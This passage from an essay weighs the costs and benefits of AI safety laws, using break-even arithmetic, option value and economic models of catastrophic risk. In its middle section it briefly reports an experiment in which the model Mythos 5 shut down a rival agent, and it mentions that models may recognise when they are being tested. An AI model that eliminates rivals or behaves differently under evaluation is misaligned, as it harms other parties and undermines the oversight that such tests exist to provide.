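None of these percentages is the probability of a disaster, which would require somebody to want one, get a capable model without working safeguards, break into something important undetected, and then do enormous damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a serious attempt in a given year is 50%, the chance that the attackers get an unguarded model is 20%, the chance that they break in undetected is 20%, and the chance that the damage reaches $1 trillion is 10%. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of disaster a year. A model that doubled the attackers' chance of breaking in undetected would raise that to 0.4%.

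Wider access could matter more. If an equally capable model were free to download, the second figure might rise from 20% to nearly 100%, and the total to about 1%. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

OpenAI rates models by what they can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This is a sensible trigger for stronger safeguards, but a model could pass the threshold without ever being involved in an attack.

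For loss of control, companies publish judgements instead of frequencies. The main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely". For example, it says the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 will value a safeguard against such misalignment fifty times as highly as a reader who takes it to mean one in 1,000. Anthropic lists several reasons why it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

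Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment, where several AI agents competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The researchers had designed the situation to bring out bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

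Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

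The reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating, because a risk that is low only while models are weak will rise as they improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a much larger amount of private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

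Numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, these chances come to roughly 0.16% and 0.03% a year.

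Both exercises predate today's models, and both covered events far worse than the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Officials who see secret intelligence may know more, but they rarely give figures. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned on 5 December of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI-assisted weapons and attacks on infrastructure. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports the speech and the prime minister's statement that a recent attack on Britain's welfare department was "AI-enabled". The attack is good evidence that such incidents happen, but it tells us much less about the risk of trillion-dollar ones.

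### A break-even test

Legislators can ask how likely a disaster must be to justify a law. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of the danger that the law removes. The law is justified if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than its yearly cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the average loss is $20 billion a year. Suppose also that a disclosure law makes five developers each spend $10 million a year on paperwork. The law would then cost $50 million a year and pay for itself if it removed 0.25% of the risk. Few people could be confident about whether a disclosure law would remove more or less than that.

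A trillion dollars is not an extreme figure for a disaster. American agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 77,000 deaths. The 2% annual chance is more debatable, because it implies an 18% chance of at least one such disaster in ten years, which many critics of the laws would think far too high.

The delay a law causes costs much more than the paperwork it requires. If a law delays $100 billion a year of benefits by one month, the one-time cost is about $8.3 billion. If it also removes 10% of the danger, it saves an average of $2 billion a year, which covers the cost of the delay in just over four years, ignoring interest.

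| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Share of the danger a $50 million-a-year law must remove | Years to repay a one-month delay if the law removes 10% | Years if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 833 | 8,333 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 83 | 833 |
| 2% | 0.25% | 4.2 | 42 |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.8 | 8.3 |

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, a paperwork law is reasonable only to someone who thinks it removes a twentieth of the danger, and even a short delay would take most of a lifetime to do more good than harm. At 10%, the burden of the paperwork is trivial by comparison, and a month's delay may be well worth it. Two people who disagree only about this chance can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same bill, and the published forecasts don't settle which of them is right.

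The effect of the law, *r*, gets much less attention than *p*, but the result depends on it just as much. One can estimate *r* in steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disaster would involve a developer the law covers, a 10% chance that the law would have changed what that developer did, and a 20% chance that the change would have prevented the disaster. The law then removes 1% of the danger, which is worth $200 million a year at a *p* of 2%. If each guess is double the true value, the law removes only 0.125% of the danger, which is worth $25 million a year, less than a $50 million cost. The law could even add to the danger by encouraging tests in insecure conditions, like the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

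The delay example also assumes that the delay happens only once. If AI's benefits grow by $100 billion every year and a law keeps the country permanently one month behind, the loss is $8.3 billion every year. At a *p* of 2%, the law would then have to remove about 42% of the danger. A single pause for a particular purpose is therefore much easier to justify than a rule that slows every new model.

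Suspension orders need a separate calculation, since officials would decide on each one. If a model produces $20 billion a year of benefits that users couldn't get from a rival, suspending it for 45 days costs about $2.5 billion. That is worthwhile if the order has more than about a one-in-400 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster. On these figures, officials could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still do more good than harm. But no government would survive that record for long, and after a few false alarms customers would start to avoid American models, a loss that the $2.5 billion doesn't include.

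The formula also assumes that all disasters are the same size, which leaves out smaller ones. If there were a 50% chance each year of an incident costing $1 billion, the average annual loss would be $500 million. Preventing a tenth of that loss would cover the $50 million in paperwork, even without counting any trillion-dollar disaster.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

The break-even test assumes that a government chooses once and cannot revise the decision later. In practice, a government can learn more and change its policy, unless something irreversible has already happened. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

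Suppose a company could publish the weights of a model that would bring $10 billion of benefits, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden ability that would lead to $2 trillion of damage. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The expected loss is $20 billion, twice the benefits, so the company shouldn't publish now. But if $5 billion of testing and delay would reliably reveal the danger, the company could test first and publish only if the model was safe. That plan is worth $4.9 billion on average, more than publishing at once or never publishing.

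Now suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off early enough to limit the damage to $20 billion. With the same 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss falls to $0.2 billion, and the company should release the model immediately. Only the ability to reverse the decision has changed, which is a good reason to be stricter about open weights than about models that a developer can withdraw. The testing plan, however, is worth its $5 billion cost only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

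Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to government itself. They start from five assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within the next ten years or so.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules.
- Nobody yet knows how and when it will arrive or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it is dual-use and matters to national security.
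- Governments need a long time to build the ability to govern it well.

Winter and Bullock think the market alone would neglect dangers whose harm falls on the public. But they reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act decisively against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. They think following it could push development abroad and delay benefits, and that it doesn't specify what governments should regulate. They want governments to prepare to regulate by imposing reporting duties, protecting whistleblowers, sharing information with allies, writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and building the capacity to test models before release.

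The argument depends mostly on the fifth assumption, because a government that could hire experts and write good rules within a few weeks of a clear warning would lose little by waiting. California's experience supports Winter and Bullock here. The state took about a year after the veto of SB 1047 to sign a much lighter law, and in early 2026 it was still deciding how to receive incident reports.

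They say their measures would place only a negligible burden on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for reporting and whistleblower protection, both already in SB 53. It is less plausible for testing, because the measures include mandatory government testing before release, which could delay useful models. Keeping options open also gives officials powers they might misuse, as many people think they did when they suspended Anthropic's models in June.

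Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies a month before a treatment arrives loses as much as someone killed in an attack. Bad rules can also become permanent once companies and officials have organised their work around them. The value of keeping options open therefore favours measures that are easy to undo, rather than regulation in general.

### Slower adoption while society learns

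In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how society learns whether a new technology is dangerous. In their model, the technology raises productivity in many industries but might be open to disastrous misuse. Each year without a disaster makes it somewhat less likely that the danger is real. If a disaster does happen, some of the industries that adopted the technology can't simply go back to the old one.

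In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as the fear of disaster fades. Surprisingly, society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves more quickly, provided the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains. A more powerful technology would do more harm if it proved dangerous, so it is more useful to learn whether it is dangerous before adopting it widely.

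That result depends on the assumption about proportional damage. The assumption seems reasonable for hacking, because an AI model that is better at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. It is much less convincing for an AI model that reads X-rays, which could become far more accurate without becoming more useful to a terrorist. The analysis also assumes that society learns as time passes. If people learn about AI's dangers mostly by using it, slower adoption would slow that learning.

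Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies adopt new technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage, much as supporters of the frontier laws argue. But they find that a single rule for every industry generally can't fix this, because the possible damage differs between industries. A regulator might let hospitals and schools use a model before electricity grids can. This approach is close to Andrew Ng's preference for regulating uses, though he might not share the reasons for it, and it barely addresses the danger from a model that nobody has released.

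### Extra income against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep the income it has reached and face no further risk.

Whether AI's gains justify its risks depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In the model, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. At the current ratio, that risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, so some AI is worth the risk. But the ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less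 need of extra money. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the risk is then equivalent to losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly *v* rises. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, *v* rises slowly, and society should run AI for 40 years. By then, people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If the benefit of extra income fades somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of around 4%. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so this technical choice changes the acceptable risk roughly eightfold.

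Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also reduces mortality. Someone who is already comfortable may gain little from a second car but a great deal from another 30 healthy years. As a rough example, suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the one before. That person can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life. Halving the chance of death raises this to about 67 years, so a risk of immediate extinction of up to about 25% would be worth taking, even with no increase in income.

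So the case for accepting a serious risk depends much more on medical gains than on productivity gains. But AI's medical gains are the slowest to arrive, because clinical trials take years. Nobody has shown that AI will halve mortality, and a law that restrains the riskiest new models while letting laboratories keep using today's tools might preserve most of the medical benefit.

Jones' example treats the yearly risk as fixed, so the only choice is when to stop using AI. Supporters of safety laws believe that care can reduce the risk. If it fell from 1% to 0.5% a year in his example, society could keep using AI until *v* reached 20. People who want to use AI for a long time therefore have a strong reason to pay for safety first.

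### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, makes the best-known recent argument against long delays in developing AI. He considers only people alive now. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they will all die within about a century. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

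In his simplest calculation, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Taking the gamble would therefore give people more years on average, as long as the chance of immediate death was below about 97%. Even if superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the gamble would still give more years on average with a risk of death of up to 77%.

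These percentages compare building superintelligence now with *never* building it. Hardly any bill before a legislature would ban it forever, so the more useful comparison is between building it now and building it slightly later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, waiting a year saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. For a one-month delay, the threshold is about 0.06 points. If Dario Amodei is right that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, his proposal to slow down would easily meet that threshold.

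Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with fuller models, in which safety improves with time. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers probably learn most about a system's dangers once they can study it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A short restriction on using a new model, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, fits this advice much better than an indefinite moratorium.

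The largest assumption is that only existing people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He need not have changed his mind, since the two papers answer different questions, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on who is counted. Many people find both extremes hard to accept. Counting only people alive today leaves out one's own future grandchildren, while giving full weight to every possible descendant makes the eight billion people now alive almost irrelevant.

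People also dispute whether a death from delay should count the same as a death from an attack. One view is that the disease kills the patient and the regulator merely fails to help, much as nobody blames a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. That seems right for research that might have produced a treatment. It seems wrong if a government forbids a company to supply a treatment that already works, which is closer to stopping a surgeon in the middle of an operation. The catastrophic-risk laws would almost always delay possible treatments rather than withhold working ones. But a FRONTIER Act order against a model that hospitals already relied on could withhold a working treatment, so legislators might reasonably require better evidence for such an order than for delaying a model nobody has used.

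### Tiny probabilities and speculative cures

A well-known weakness of expected-value arithmetic is that a large enough loss can justify anything. At $13 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be worth about $100 quadrillion. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from AI is one in a million and a law removes a thousandth of that risk. The law would be worth about $100 million a year, twice the cost of the paperwork in the earlier example. Counting future generations as well would let almost any law pass this test, however burdensome it was and however little it reduced the risk.

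Winter and Bullock come close to this when they write that almost anything governments do to improve the odds, even marginally, will be worth its cost. Their own proposals are modest, but someone could use the same claim to defend a ban on AI research. An opponent of the law could also use it, by guessing that there is a one-in-a-million chance that slowing American companies lets a hostile government build a dangerous superintelligence first. Multiplied by the same $100 quadrillion, that guess counts against the law as heavily as the first guess counted for it, so the result depends on which of two invented numbers is slightly bigger.

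Hopes of a cure can distort the calculation in the same way. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the next model leads to treatments that save ten million lives a year. A month's delay would then lose 83 lives on average, valued at just over $1 billion, but this estimate rests on a guess that nobody can check. A company could make the same claim about every model, and no safety rule that caused any delay would look justified.

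Some improbable disasters are still worth preparing for. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and engineers design dams for floods that come once in a thousand years. But insurers and engineers have records of past fires and rainfall, and they understand how the damage happens. A claim about AI deserves more weight when someone can describe the steps from the model to the outcome and has observed at least some of them.

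By that standard, a large AI-assisted cyberattack is no longer speculative, since models have broken into a hardened test network and agents have attacked a real company. The evidence for an AI-assisted pandemic is weaker, because the trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, though it tested much older models. Extinction depends on several steps that nobody has seen. There is good evidence that AI saves time on programming and speeds up the design of drug candidates. An end to ageing has about as little evidence behind it as extinction, so anyone who gives full weight to one should explain why they give less to the other.

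Legislators could apply the same standard to likely gains and catastrophic risks by requiring developers to write down how they weighed them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have done part of this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for doing so and the limits of the assessments it relied on. The enacted law has no such requirement. A company that expected great medical benefits could have stated which ones, how soon and for whom, and outsiders could have checked a few years later whether any had arrived.
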